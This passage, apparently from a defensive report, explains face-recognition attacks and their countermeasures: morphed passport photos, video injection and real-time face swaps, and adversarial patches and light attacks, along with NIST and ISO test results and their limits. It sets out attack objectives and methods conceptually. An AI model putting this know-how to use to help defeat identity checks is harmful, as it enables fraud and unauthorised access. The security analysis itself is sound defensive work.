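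These figures are a poor guide to how common morphs are. Ngan and Grother point out that the known cases came to light through traditional border and immigration checks, and that the total is hard to estimate without technical detection. The Slovenian cases also suggest that the count depends heavily on whether someone happens to uncover an organised group.

### Better morphs, and people who miss them

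*The Magic Passport* predates today's image generators. Early morphs aligned two photographs and blended them, which could leave ghostly edges or odd textures around the eyes, nostrils and lips. Neural image generators came next, and then diffusion models, which build a new image by gradually removing noise. A generated face need not contain the seams that blending leaves. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) tests its detector on all three kinds of morph. Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues (2026) synthesise a photorealistic face from a compact representation of identity.

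Researchers disagree about how much harder this makes detection. Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology told a workshop in May 2026 that diffusion morphs are the hardest to detect, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. But the detector in *FD-MAD* (2026), which analyses image frequencies, clearly separates diffusion morphs from genuine photographs, and both it and its competitors perform worst on an older type of morph. Diffusion seems to replace the old traces of morphing with new ones, so a detector must be able to pick up the new ones.

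Human inspection is weak against any of these methods. In a study presented at the same workshop, untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of evenly blended morphs as photographs of the fraudster. Telling people about morphs improved this by only 10%, and other studies found that people who check identities for a living did no better than the public. People are bad at matching a stranger to a picture, even though they can recognise friends in very different photographs. David Robertson, who presented the study, recommends choosing border staff for their natural talent at matching faces.

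### One photograph or two

For a first passport application, an office may have only the submitted photograph. A single-image detector searches it for traces of morphing. The detector learns these traces from examples, so it works best on morphs made with the same software. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) report in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that, with false alarms held to 1%, single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs. A detector from the University of Bologna missed only 5% of the morphs in one set, but the software that made that set used techniques also developed by the university.

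Morphs are harder to detect in paper applications. When NIST printed and scanned those photographs, the Bologna detector missed considerably more morphs, and most other detectors flagged nearly every photograph, including the genuine ones. Many countries that accept applications by post handle photographs this way.

Single-image detectors have since become much better at catching morphs made with software covered in their training. In August 2025, NIST reported that the best could catch up to 100% of these at a false alarm rate of 1%, but that accuracy could fall well below 40% on morphs made with unfamiliar software. *R-FLoRA* (2026) reports that its own method transfers better, but finds that existing detectors still lose accuracy on unseen people and morphing processes.

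A border gate also captures a live image, which the traveller cannot edit beforehand, assuming nobody has tampered with the camera or its connection. A "differential" detector examines how this image differs from the passport photograph. In the toy example, subtracting the live embedding A from the morph M gives (−0.29, 0.71), which points mostly towards B. If the passport photograph is genuine, the difference comes from ageing, lighting and pose, and should not point towards another person. *Face Re-morphing* (2026) describes a representative method, by Scherhag and colleagues, that feeds this difference to a classifier.

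Comparison generalises better because it relies on the second person's identity, and every useful morph must contain enough of that identity for the person to match, whatever software the attacker uses. NIST found that the best comparison detectors caught 72 to 90% of morphs across both open-source and closed-source software.

Demorphing tries to recover the second person. In the toy example, scaling the morph up to (1, 1) and subtracting A leaves (0, 1), which is B. Real methods have to reconstruct a face image. Earlier ones assumed every document photograph was a morph, a serious flaw when nearly all are genuine. Ismayilov and Spreeuwers (2026) designed their method to avoid that assumption. A reconstructed face could give investigators a lead on the accomplice.

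Comparing the passport photograph with a live image also has weaknesses. Løvåsdal, an adviser at Norway's police directorate, warns that ageing over a passport's ten-year life makes detection much harder for both people and algorithms. *Dealing with Subject Similarity in Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (Di Domenico, Borghi and colleagues, 2024) shows that results also depend on how closely the live person resembles the morph. A morph made mostly from the traveller's face is harder to detect because it contains less of the other person's. But it also looks less like that other person, which raises the risk of discovery if they have to collect the passport in person.

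### How NIST measures the problem

NIST has tested morph detectors since 2018 on images that developers have not seen, and it also measures how easily morphs deceive ordinary face recognition. The main measure on NIST's *FATE MORPH* page is the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), the share of morphs that match both contributors. The lower of a morph's two scores decides whether it counts:

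MMPMR = (morphs whose lower score reaches the threshold) / (all morphs tested)

If the threshold is 0.5 and four morphs score 0.71 and 0.65; 0.80 and 0.40; 0.60 and 0.55; and 0.45 and 0.30 against the two people blended in each, only the first and third morphs match both people, so the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR) is 50%. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

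In 2022 Ngan and colleagues found that more accurate algorithms tended to be more vulnerable to morphs, which Busch (2022), in *Face Image Morphing*, calls the "morphing attack paradox". An algorithm built to resist morphs had a mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR) of only 4.8%, but it failed to match 11.2% of genuine pairs, an error rate no busy airport would accept. A general-purpose algorithm in the same comparison missed 1.2% of genuine pairs but had an MMPMR of 39%.

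Four years later the trade-off had barely changed. In May 2026 Mei Ngan of NIST presented seven years of results for five leading developers. Their miss rates on ordinary photographs had fallen markedly, but their vulnerability to morphs had improved little if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. She hopes that work on telling twins apart will also solve the morphing problem. That may take a while, since NIST has shown two leading algorithms falsely matching twins, and even siblings, with scores that should occur in fewer than one in two million comparisons of different people.

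The international standard ISO/IEC 20059:2025 adds a stricter measure, morphing attack potential, which tabulates how many recognition attempts succeed with a morph and on how many systems. A morph that works repeatedly on several systems is more dangerous than one that succeeded once on a single product, because a traveller may not know which system a gate uses. Test reports that follow the standard call the share of missed morphs MACER and the false alarm rate BSCER, which correspond to APCER and BPCER.

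Ngan also said that one of the leading comparison detectors now catches about 72% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%. In 2022 the best one caught between 64% and 91% at that rate, depending on the type of morph, so progress looks modest. NIST has since added newer morphs to the test, including two diffusion-based types, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

### A million applications

Suppose a passport office receives a million applications, 100 of them with morphs, and has a trusted earlier photograph of every applicant. The detector finds 72 morphs and misses 28. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 genuine photographs, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of flags that are real is

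72 / (72 + 9,999) ≈ 0.7%

or about one in 140. The figure of 100 morphs is invented, since nobody knows the true number. With only ten, about one flag in 1,400 would be real.

Reviewing every flag at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one employee's working year. A national passport office might consider that worthwhile to stop 72 fraudulent passports. But people are poor at spotting morphs, so ten minutes of looking at a photograph may not settle whether it is one. If the office instead called in every flagged applicant for a new photograph, 9,999 honest people would have to make the trip.

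The detector becomes much more useful if other information reduces the number of applications it has to check. Ricardo Neisse of Frontex argues in Biometric Update's *Better policy, not just innovation, will protect against biometric morph attacks* that detectors with error rates that look too high may still help guards when combined with other risk signals. If those signals narrowed the pool to 10,000 applications that included all 100 morphs, the same detector would raise 99 false alarms, and 42% of its flags would be real. Ngan and Grother suggest a similar approach for border gates, which could skip morph detection for passports from countries that take the photographs themselves.

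They also mention lowering the face-match threshold slightly, so that the two checks together don't reject too many travellers. That seems a poor trade-off, because a lower threshold also lets more morphs match.

### Searching, second biometrics and supervised photographs

In the near term, Ngan suggests running detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards. This way, false alarms don't delay anyone at the gate, and the agency gets a first estimate of how common morphs are. The drawback is that a traveller with a morphed passport may be gone before anyone investigates.

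Passport offices can also detect morphs with the one-to-many search that many already run to find duplicate applications. When someone renews a passport with a genuine photograph, the search returns their earlier pictures with very high scores. A morph returns lower but still elevated scores, sometimes for two different people. Ngan and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise this pattern in the top two scores, using a database of 1.6 million people.

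| Earlier photographs in the database | Morphs caught at 1 false alarm in 1,000 | Morphs caught at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several of the applicant | 83% | 98% |
| One each of the applicant and the second person | 74% | 92% |
| One of the applicant only | 65% | 77% |

At the stricter setting in the top row, the imaginary passport office would catch 83 of its 100 morphs and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly one flagged photograph in 13 would be a morph. The search works only for renewals. For new applicants with no earlier photograph on file, it caught at most 0.2% of morphs.

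The test conditions were favourable because all the morphs came from one program and the database contained only genuine photographs taken by officials. In a country that has accepted applicants' own photographs for years, the database may already contain morphs, and a new morph of the same two people could then look like an ordinary renewal.

Checking a second biometric avoids the problem of the blended face. Some passports store fingerprints or iris images, which officials usually collect in person. The accomplice's fingerprints will not match the traveller's, even if the photograph matches the traveller's face. Ngan cites Singapore's Changi Airport as one that checks more than one biometric.

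If the only evidence is a flagged face, Ngan and Grother recommend sending the traveller to a second inspection and taking a new, high-quality photograph. Officers can look for scars, moles or ear shapes that differ, then compare the passport photograph with the new one. A genuine passport photograph should usually score better against the new photograph than against the hurried one from the gate. A score that stays unusually low on a recent passport is evidence of a morph, though surgery or injury can also lower the score.

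NIST regards keeping morphs out of documents as the most effective defence. In supervised capture, an official or vetted photographer takes the picture and sends it directly to the issuing agency. Ngan and colleagues listed Norway and Sweden as using live enrolment in 2022, with Germany to follow in 2025. Under EU rules on identity cards, live enrolment is only something member states "could consider". Unattended photo booths are a weaker alternative and need presentation attack detection, because an applicant could otherwise hold up a morph on a tablet.

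Supervised capture takes effect slowly, because passports issued under the old rules remain valid for up to ten years and travellers keep arriving from countries that still accept submitted photographs. An employer can act faster by photographing its own staff for their badges, which keeps a morph out of the site's database. This precaution does not help if a new employee proved their identity with a morphed passport, because the background check would then have examined the accomplice's record.

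## False video inserted behind the camera

An injection attack feeds false images or video into a face recognition system at a point after the camera. No paper, screen or mask is in front of the sensor, so the images need not contain the ink dots, moiré patterns or tablet edges that help presentation attack detection (PAD) catch other attacks.

Better presentation attack detection (PAD) gives attackers a reason to switch to injected video. Carta (2025) points out in *Injection attack* that good liveness detection easily spots a screen, while injected video avoids that check and loses little or no quality. Carta runs CLR Labs, a French testing laboratory, and edits both the European specification on injection attacks and the planned international standard.

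The usual target is a remote identity check, in which people photograph their passport and face with their own phone or computer, so an attacker controls the camera. A camera fixed to a gate is harder to attack because the attacker first needs access to its cable or network.

### Where the false image enters

ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of the international standard, describes two families of attack. In one, the attacker uses software or hardware that the application accepts as a real camera. In the other, the real camera works normally, but the attacker replaces its images inside the application or on the link to the server. Encrypting that link protects the video only between the application and the server. If false video enters earlier, the application encrypts and sends it as it would real video.

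Inserting false video is easier on a computer, because its owner can install almost anything. It usually takes more skill on a phone, but according to ISO/IEC, no application on either device can confirm that its data come from a trusted camera.

To succeed, an attacker has to deliver the video unnoticed, and the video has to look genuine and match the right person. If these steps are independent,

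P(success) = P(delivery unnoticed) × P(video passes as genuine) × P(match)

With invented values of 10%, 20% and 95% for the three factors, an attempt has a 1.9% chance of success. But a delivery method that works once will probably work again on the same version of the application. That raises the first factor to nearly 100%, and about one attempt in five succeeds.

Software can also automate injection attempts, whereas somebody has to hold up every printed photograph. In Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*, Chris Allgrove of Ingenium, a British testing laboratory, says that injection is probably slightly harder to start than a presentation attack but scales in a way that presentation attacks do not.

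### Why a face swap can follow instructions

Random challenges work well against recordings. If the server picks the order of five movements at random, a video made in advance must match one of 120 possible orders, which is roughly the variety ISO/IEC suggests. Limits on retries still matter, because the chance of at least one match in 100 automated attempts is about 57%.

Real-time face swapping gets around the check. The attacker sits in front of a camera and follows the system's prompts while software replaces their face with the victim's in every frame. The response is correct because a live person turned their head at the right moment. The video also passes face matching because the face it shows is the victim's.

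The challenge still helps because it rules out prepared video, from which an attacker with enough time can remove most flaws. A live swap has to keep up with the camera, and ISO/IEC notes that it usually has many detectable defects. Unusual head angles or an object moving in front of the face can produce more. The challenge will probably help less as live swaps improve.

### From a phone to a door

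Remote checks affect physical security when a site uses them to enrol staff, contractors or visitors before they arrive. If someone enrols under a false identity, the gate will later admit them even if it is working correctly.

Whether a short video of the victim is enough depends on what enrolment produces. It is enough if enrolment produces a badge or phone pass and nobody compares faces at the door. If enrolment produces a face template, the video creates a template of the victim, and the door should reject the attacker. The attacker would then need to inject a morph, a case that ISO/IEC also lists.

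A simple precaution is to take a new photograph at a staffed desk on the person's first visit and compare it with the remote image and the identity document. This should catch a borrowed badge, though a good morph might still pass. The check also comes too late to protect anything the person could already access online.

Border agencies face the same problem with travellers. Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence's *2026 Injection Attack Detection Market Report & Buyer's Guide* (2026) rates remote enrolment and visa applications through apps as a higher risk than physical checkpoints and airport gates. But in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, experts at the European Association for Biometrics (EAB) warn that border systems increasingly rely on digital transmission, which could expose them to injection too.

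### How common the attacks are

Most published figures come from companies that sell defences. iProov, a supplier of face verification, counted 741% more injection attacks in a year, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attack surge spreads to iOS*. On Apple's mobile devices, it counted 1,151% more in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier. But iProov (2026) gives 740% as the growth on Apple devices alone, so it is unclear what the 741% figure measures.

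Neither account gives a starting number, and a rise from 10 attacks to 84 is the same percentage increase as one from 10,000 to 84,000. iProov's count can also rise because the company wins customers, detects more attacks or has one attacker who automates retries. The count leaves out unnoticed attacks and doesn't show how many attempts would have succeeded against another product.

Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) reports a projection by another seller, Shufti. Forged documents made up 11.9% of the deepfake fraud that Shufti recorded in 2025, and the company expects them to increase by 3,892%. This increase accounts for about 94% of the total projected rise. Live video deepfakes and face swaps, together 45.7% of the 2025 total, would hardly grow.

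Forecasts can also change as people repeat them. Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence expect injection attempts to grow from 122 million in 2026 to 301 million by 2028, with more than 4 billion checks a year to detect them. Biometric Update later reported the 4 billion checks as attacks, which is 13 times the forecast of 301 million.

Police or court figures for checking these counts are hard to find. The testing laboratories offer some indirect evidence, though they too profit from concern about the problem. Allgrove cites an online community of 45,000 users that shares information on such attacks. In Biometric Update's *BixeLab clarifies levels in biometrics testing, launches compliance platform*, Ted Dunstone, head of the Australian laboratory BixeLab, describes a financial institution whose new digital service was "inundated" with deepfakes and other AI-enabled fraud within a week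 of opening. An enrolment page open only to invited staff is presumably a less attractive target.

### Defences and what they assume

One defence checks that the device and application are unaltered by looking for a false camera, a modified operating system or an emulator (a program that imitates a phone). The check may run on a device the attacker controls, so it works only if the attacker cannot deceive it. Attackers can try to hide their changes, and BixeLab's test of an Advance.AI product included such concealment, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance*.

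With signed capture, the camera attaches a cryptographic signature to each image. If anyone alters or replaces the image, the server finds that the signature no longer matches. This works only if the signing key stays secret and the camera signs the image before any software the attacker can change handles it. A signature also doesn't show whether the camera recorded a real face or a photograph, so PAD is still necessary.

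The EAB's experts consider signing video in the camera's firmware technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon. Many consumer cameras remain unprotected. A site that enrols people on its own equipment, however, can specify the camera.

Besides asking the person to move, the server can vary the light from the screen or tell the camera to change focus, then check the video for the effect. These checks work only if the attacker can neither learn the challenge early nor fake the response fast enough. ISO/IEC therefore calls for the server to choose the challenge, protect the instruction on its way to the device and preferably analyse the response itself.

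Forensic software searches the video for signs of synthesis, such as blur around the eyes or mouth. It relies on new generators leaving traces similar to those of known ones. It cannot detect a stolen, unaltered video of the real person, which has no such traces. Random challenges work well against stolen video but poorly against live swaps, which contain the most traces for forensic software to detect, so the two methods complement each other.

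Human reviewers may not catch false video that the software misses. Security Management calls human review of deepfake images and video unreliable, but the study it cites tested voices. Participants correctly identified the voices as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

Supervised enrolment puts an official, not the attacker, in control of the camera. This relies on the official being honest and checking the identity document properly, and people have to travel to the desk. The official needs to be in the room, because a remote operator adds at most five points on ISO/IEC's scale of attack difficulty, where the top category starts at 40. If a guard stands close by and checks thoroughly, the laboratory can rate the attack "not practical".

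### Testing standards in late 2026

The European specification is CEN/TS 18099, CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). CEN, the European standards committee, approved it provisionally for an initial three years and planned to ask its members after two years whether it could become a full European Standard. Laboratories already refer to a 2025 edition, and SIS published a Swedish adoption, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), in February 2026.

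The CEN test does not cover presentation attacks or the quality of cryptographic components. A product can therefore pass and still accept a printed photograph, and the test does not replace a separate review of signed capture.

The international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, is unfinished. In mid-2026, its status page still listed it as a working draft, although Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence report that it has been approved for the next stage, a committee draft. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), an article sponsored by the laboratory iBeta, gives 2027 as the planned publication date. ISO/IEC is also developing a separate standard, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, which will cover how to test deepfake detectors.

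European regulation gives qualified trust service providers, which supply regulated services such as electronic signatures, until the end of 2026 to complete tests that include injection attacks, according to Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*. The deadline does not cover employers enrolling their own staff, but it should give them more tested products to choose from.

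### What a pass is worth

Under the ISO/IEC draft, a laboratory first tries to find a way to deliver false video. If it cannot do so in the time allowed, it need not test any false video. For the "Substantial" level, it must attempt at least two delivery methods, prepare at least 10 kinds of false media and spend 25 person-days. The "High" level requires three methods, 15 kinds of media and at least 30 days.

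The laboratory then scores each successful attack by the effort it took, with points for time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and similar factors. It awards these points once for discovering the attack and once for repeating it. Scores of 30 to 39 count as Substantial and scores of 40 or more as High. To pass, a product's error rate on genuine presentations must match the rate declared before the test, and no successful attack may score at or below the level of the test. A product can pass at Substantial even if an attack rated High fooled it, and the draft treats that attack as residual risk.

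A score can fall quickly when attack tools spread. Suppose a laboratory needs more than 25 days (10 points), several kinds of expert (7), custom-built equipment (4) and sensitive information from the developer (4) to discover an attack. Repeating it takes up to a week (6), an expert (4) and the same equipment (6). The total is 41, so a product tested at Substantial could still pass. If someone later publishes a tool that lets a layperson discover the attack and repeat it, each in under a day, the total drops to 4. The product would now fail, but its old certificate would still show a pass. Allgrove therefore recommends regular retesting.

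Level numbers are a poor guide because laboratories number their tests differently. iBeta's Level 2 corresponds to the European level Substantial, Ingenium's Level 2 corresponds to High, and BixeLab calls its injection test Level 5. Buyers should ask which European level a product met.

Three published results show how much tests can differ. BixeLab's *Letter of Confirmation* (2025) describes a test of FaceTec's software, ID Tech Wire (2026) relays Aware's account of its test at BixeLab, and iProov describes 40 days of testing at Ingenium.

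| Product | False media tried | Successful attacks | Genuine presentations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceTec | 48 attempts, 4 kinds | 0 | 1 of 50 |
| Aware | 600 attempts, 10 kinds | 0 | 0% |
| iProov | None, because no delivery method worked | 0 | 1.3% |

If none of 48 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, compared with 0.5% if none of 600 succeeds. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble what attackers will do. FaceTec's test was also smaller than the ISO/IEC draft requires, with four kinds of false media instead of ten and 50 genuine presentations instead of 300. BixeLab describes the test as closely aligned with the European specification but not an accredited result, and says its findings apply only to the versions and conditions tested. The main US accreditation programme for such laboratories does not yet cover injection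 tests, but France's accreditation body accredits CLR Labs for them.

Retries also complicate the FaceTec result. BixeLab counted an attack as rejected if the software responded by asking for a retry or the equivalent. The one genuine user who had to retry passed within the permitted attempts, so BixeLab recorded no blocked users. Both choices are reasonable, but a buyer should ask how many retries the attackers had.

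iProov's result is strong evidence that its software blocks the delivery methods Ingenium tried. It gives no information about how well the product recognises a deepfake, because no deepfake ever reached it. If an attacker finds another way in, that second defence will matter.

Detectors also flag some genuine users. The ISO/IEC draft recommends flagging no more than 15% of genuine presentations, which would still allow 150 false alarms among 1,000 new employees. iProov's rate would produce 13.

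Other published tests are equally favorable. Oz Forensics reported that its software stopped every attack and flagged no genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics’ biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud*. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports that Idemia Public Security also blocked every attack in a BixeLab test. But the ISO/IEC draft lets developers decide whether to publish their reports, and few would choose to release a failing one.

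By contrast, the US Department of Homeland Security's trials of PAD also revealed failures. The department is now extending its tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). If it publishes the failures again, buyers will learn more from them than from another perfect score.

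## Optimised patterns that mislead face recognition

An adversarial example is an input optimised against a model. In face recognition, it exploits the arithmetic that turns pixels into an embedding, so unlike a photograph, mask, morph or face swap, it does not need to show the victim's face. An attacker can wear the optimised pattern, project it as light or add it to an image file.

### Small changes that add up

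The simplest case is a model that multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and a model computes a score by multiplying each pixel's brightness by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. The attacker makes each pixel with a positive weight brighter by 0.01 and each pixel with a negative weight darker by 0.01. Each change raises the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so all 10,000 together raise it by 1.

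On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, a change of 0.01 is about two and a half levels, which few people would notice. Camera noise of the same size does almost no harm because its effects mostly cancel out. The noise's typical total effect is √10,000 × 0.0001, or 0.01, which is a hundredth of what the attacker achieves by choosing the direction of every change.

If no pixel may change by more than ε, the largest possible shift is

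ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A larger image adds terms to this sum without making the change to any one pixel more visible. ArcFace's crop is 112 by 112 pixels in three colours, or 37,632 numbers, so weights of the same size would allow a shift of nearly 3.8.

A deep network is nonlinear, but it responds almost linearly to very small changes in its input. Its gradient gives how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, so it plays the same role as the weights in a linear model. A white-box attacker calculates the gradient with the same software used to train networks, changes the image slightly, recalculates and repeats.

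### The objective for faces

For face recognition, the score is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. Let f be the network, x the attacker's image, δ the change to it, t the victim's template and o the attacker's own. The attacker then solves one of two problems:

Impersonation: maximise cos(f(x + δ), t), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Evasion: minimise cos(f(x + δ), o), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Evasion is usually easier than impersonation. With a cosine similarity threshold of 0.5, two embeddings match if they lie within 60 degrees of each other. If the attacker's live image starts 30 degrees from their own template, evasion means moving the embedding more than 60 degrees from that template, in any direction. Impersonation means moving it from about 90 degrees to within 60 degrees of one particular stranger's template, and few directions in a 512-dimensional space lead there.

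*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) found that evasion worked much better than impersonation against systems that search for the same person across several cameras. Evasion patterns cut mean average precision, a measure of how highly the right person ranks in the results, from 72% to 0.4% on a model the attacker could not inspect. Impersonation patterns succeeded 27% of the time.

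If a door's face recognition system searches thousands of templates, an impostor who would accept any enrolled identity can target the template closest to their own face, which makes impersonation easier. Evasion won't get an intruder through such a door, but it helps someone who is on a watchlist or whom investigators want to trace through recorded video.

### Patterns that survive a camera

An attacker who can edit the image file, for instance before injecting it or uploading it for enrolment, can make tiny changes to every pixel. Someone standing at a gate cannot, so physical attacks usually make large changes in a small area, called an adversarial patch. In the linear example, changing only 500 pixels by 0.5 each shifts the score by 500 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2.5. This is a larger shift than the invisible change to the whole image produced, but people can see the patch.

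The pattern also has to keep working when the wearer turns their head, steps back or walks into shadow. Expectation over transformation, the usual method for this, optimises the average result over many simulated conditions:

maximise the average over T of cos(f(T(x + m·δ)), t)

T is a randomly chosen combination of pose, distance and lighting. The mask m is 1 where the attacker can change the image and 0 elsewhere, which confines the pattern to something wearable or the area a projector can reach.

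Suppose one pattern scores 0.9 face-on, 0.3 with the head turned and 0.2 in dim light, while another scores 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5. Optimising for the face-on view alone would select the first pattern, which falls below a threshold of 0.5 in the other two conditions. Expectation over transformation would select the second, which has the higher average (0.55 against 0.47) and reaches the threshold in all three.

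Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, describe the method as standard for physical attacks but note that flat stickers work poorly on a curved, moving face. The average also covers only the conditions that the attacker simulated, and a site's lens, lighting and image processing may differ from these.

### Models the attacker cannot inspect

A black-box attacker cannot calculate the target network's gradients, but can optimise the pattern on a different network, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the target. This can work because networks trained for the same task on similar photographs come to rely on some of the same features. Optimising on several surrogates at once helps, because a pattern that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one.

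A pattern optimised against one face recognition network may work much less well against another. In simulations, Borsukiewicz and colleagues used a limited set of colours to optimise a face-paint pattern to evade a version of FaceNet, an older network. The pattern reduced FaceNet's accuracy to 3.7%, but a more modern network, IResNet50, remained at 83% and a third, TransFace, at 71%. With no limit on colour, the figures were 0.6%, 58% and 36% respectively. An attacker who tests only on their own surrogate model may therefore badly overestimate their chances of evading a facility's system.

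*FACESEC*, a 2021 framework for testing robustness, found that accurate knowledge of a network's architecture helps a black-box attacker far more than knowledge of its training data. Keeping the product and version secret therefore gives some protection against optimised patterns.

The alternative is hill climbing, in which the attacker repeatedly queries the target and keeps each small change that raises the score. Testing the 10,000 pixels of the linear example one at a time would take about 10,000 queries, though better search methods need far fewer. A gate that only opens or stays shut gives the attacker much less information per attempt, and a guard would probably notice someone making even 50 attempts. Owners can make this attack harder by hiding scores, limiting retries and raising an alarm on repeated near-misses.

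These precautions do not help if the attacker can practise elsewhere. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) notes that many deployments rely on commercial recognition services, such as Amazon's and Tencent's. An attacker could open an account with the same service and test patterns there without using the site's own system. They would still need a photograph of an enrolled person as a target, and the same study observes that attackers typically do not know who is enrolled. Staff photographs on a public website make a target easier to find.

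### Glasses, meshes and phone screens

*Accessorize to a crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known physical attack, in which optimised patterns printed on eyeglass frames let the wearer evade recognition or impersonate someone else. The researchers worked mainly in the white-box setting. According to Boing Boing (2016), a male researcher wearing the glasses passed as the actress Milla Jovovich with 87.87% accuracy, a figure that covers only that wearer and target. Motherboard reported a 90% success rate against the commercial software Face++.

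In a follow-up, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues again made glasses for both evasion and impersonation. Ibsen and colleagues call the experiments limited in size, but even in the least successful evasion attempt, the system misidentified the wearer in 81% of video frames. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes a larger test that projected light onto 50 people and deceived two open-source systems and one commercial one.

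These demonstrations did not show whether such attacks would work against a product with presentation attack detection (PAD) active. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* argued in 2023 that most physical attacks were either easy to detect or ineffective against commercial systems. Its attack used a printed three-dimensional shape worn on part of the face, which PAD is less likely to flag than a flat sticker. According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), it evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access control systems. This is the strongest evidence that the threat extends beyond research models. However, Huang et al. (2025), in *AdvFaceGAN*, point out that the shape has clearly visible edges, so an attendant looking at the wearer should notice it.

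In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tried to evade a commercial face recognition camera without knowing its internals. They optimised patterns on three open networks and displayed them on a phone held in front of part of the face. Five volunteers each tested five patterns five times, for 125 trials per method. The best version made the camera name the wrong person or nobody in 56% of trials, compared with 24 to 28% for three earlier attacks. The camera still recognised the person when the phone showed a blank screen or a random pattern, so the effect came from the optimised pattern and not simply from covering the face.

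The 56% figure comes from only five volunteers and could easily be much higher or lower in a larger group. The researchers did not test the manufacturer's proprietary defences, and any guard can see a phone held against a face. On the online service Face++, their best patterns lowered the average similarity to 0.755, barely below the 0.784 of the best earlier attack, so doubling the success rate on one camera is weak evidence of how the patterns would perform on another product.

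Tests on larger groups of people have produced less impressive results. Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested three painted patterns on 20 people in 1,120 photographs. Their simulation had overstated the effect but generally ranked the patterns and networks correctly. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested designed disguises worn by 39 people of different ethnicities against three open-source recognition models. They conclude that digital attacks work well but do not capture the complexity of live face recognition.

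### Attacks with light

An attacker can also use optimisation to get an ordinary photograph past PAD. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face* (2024) introduced AdvColor, which lights a printed photograph of the victim with optimised colours. The print already resembles the victim, so the light only has to get it past the anti-spoofing model. AdvColor fooled that model more than 96% of the time and the whole recognition pipeline 88% of the time. If both figures come from the same conditions, the matcher accepted about 92% of the prints that passed PAD, which is consistent with earlier tests of prints.

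These rates do not predict how a given commercial product would perform, because its anti-spoofing model may rely on different cues. A nearby guard would notice the attack as easily as any other photograph held up to a camera.

*Omni-Angle Assault* (Yuan, Li and colleagues), presented at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference, describes an attack using ultraviolet light, which a camera can detect but people cannot see. The attacker wears small light sources on the head, and a reinforcement learning program searches for effective settings without access to the target model. The abstract reports a substantial improvement over earlier black-box attacks and robustness at several viewing angles, but gives no success rate. In a lay summary, the researchers say the wearer can look completely normal while avoiding recognition.

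If that holds at real checkpoints, attendants could not spot the attack by eye. But it depends on ultraviolet light reaching the sensor, so a lens filter that blocks ultraviolet should weaken or stop it. Buyers can ask whether a camera has such a filter, and testers can check with a known ultraviolet source.

Some optical attacks need no optimised pattern. In *Ghost Attack* (October 2026), Fitzsimmons and Czajka used a reflection to lay a victim's face over another person's, with an effect similar to a face morph. They report that it deceived five open-source matchers and evaded both presentation attack detection (PAD) and morph detection.

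The matching result is plausible, since blended faces match both people, but the researchers set false match rates of 1% or 5%, 10 to 50 times the 0.1% common in other studies. The PAD result is even weaker because they photographed faces on a laptop screen instead of live people, and their PAD models accepted more than 93% of these images as genuine. A working PAD system should have flagged them as replay attacks even without the reflection. The researchers argue that live subjects would not have changed their conclusions, but only a test with live people and a competent PAD product could confirm this.

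### Altered photographs on file

Huang et al. describe an insider who enrols in a face database with a subtly altered photograph of themselves, optimised to match an accomplice as well. The attack resembles morphing, but the alteration is designed to deceive recognition networks while the face still looks like the insider's. In one example, the accomplice's similarity score was below 15% against the insider's ordinary photographs but 70% against the altered one, just above the commercial service's default threshold of 67.87%.

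As with a morph, PAD at the gate has nothing to detect. A human reviewer may also miss the alteration, because it leaves no ghosting from a second face. Photographing employees on site stops both attacks. A site that must accept uploads could compare each new picture with several trusted ones. The service in the example did this, but the altered photograph scored 69 to 73% against the insider's earlier pictures and passed.

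### The 2025 challenge

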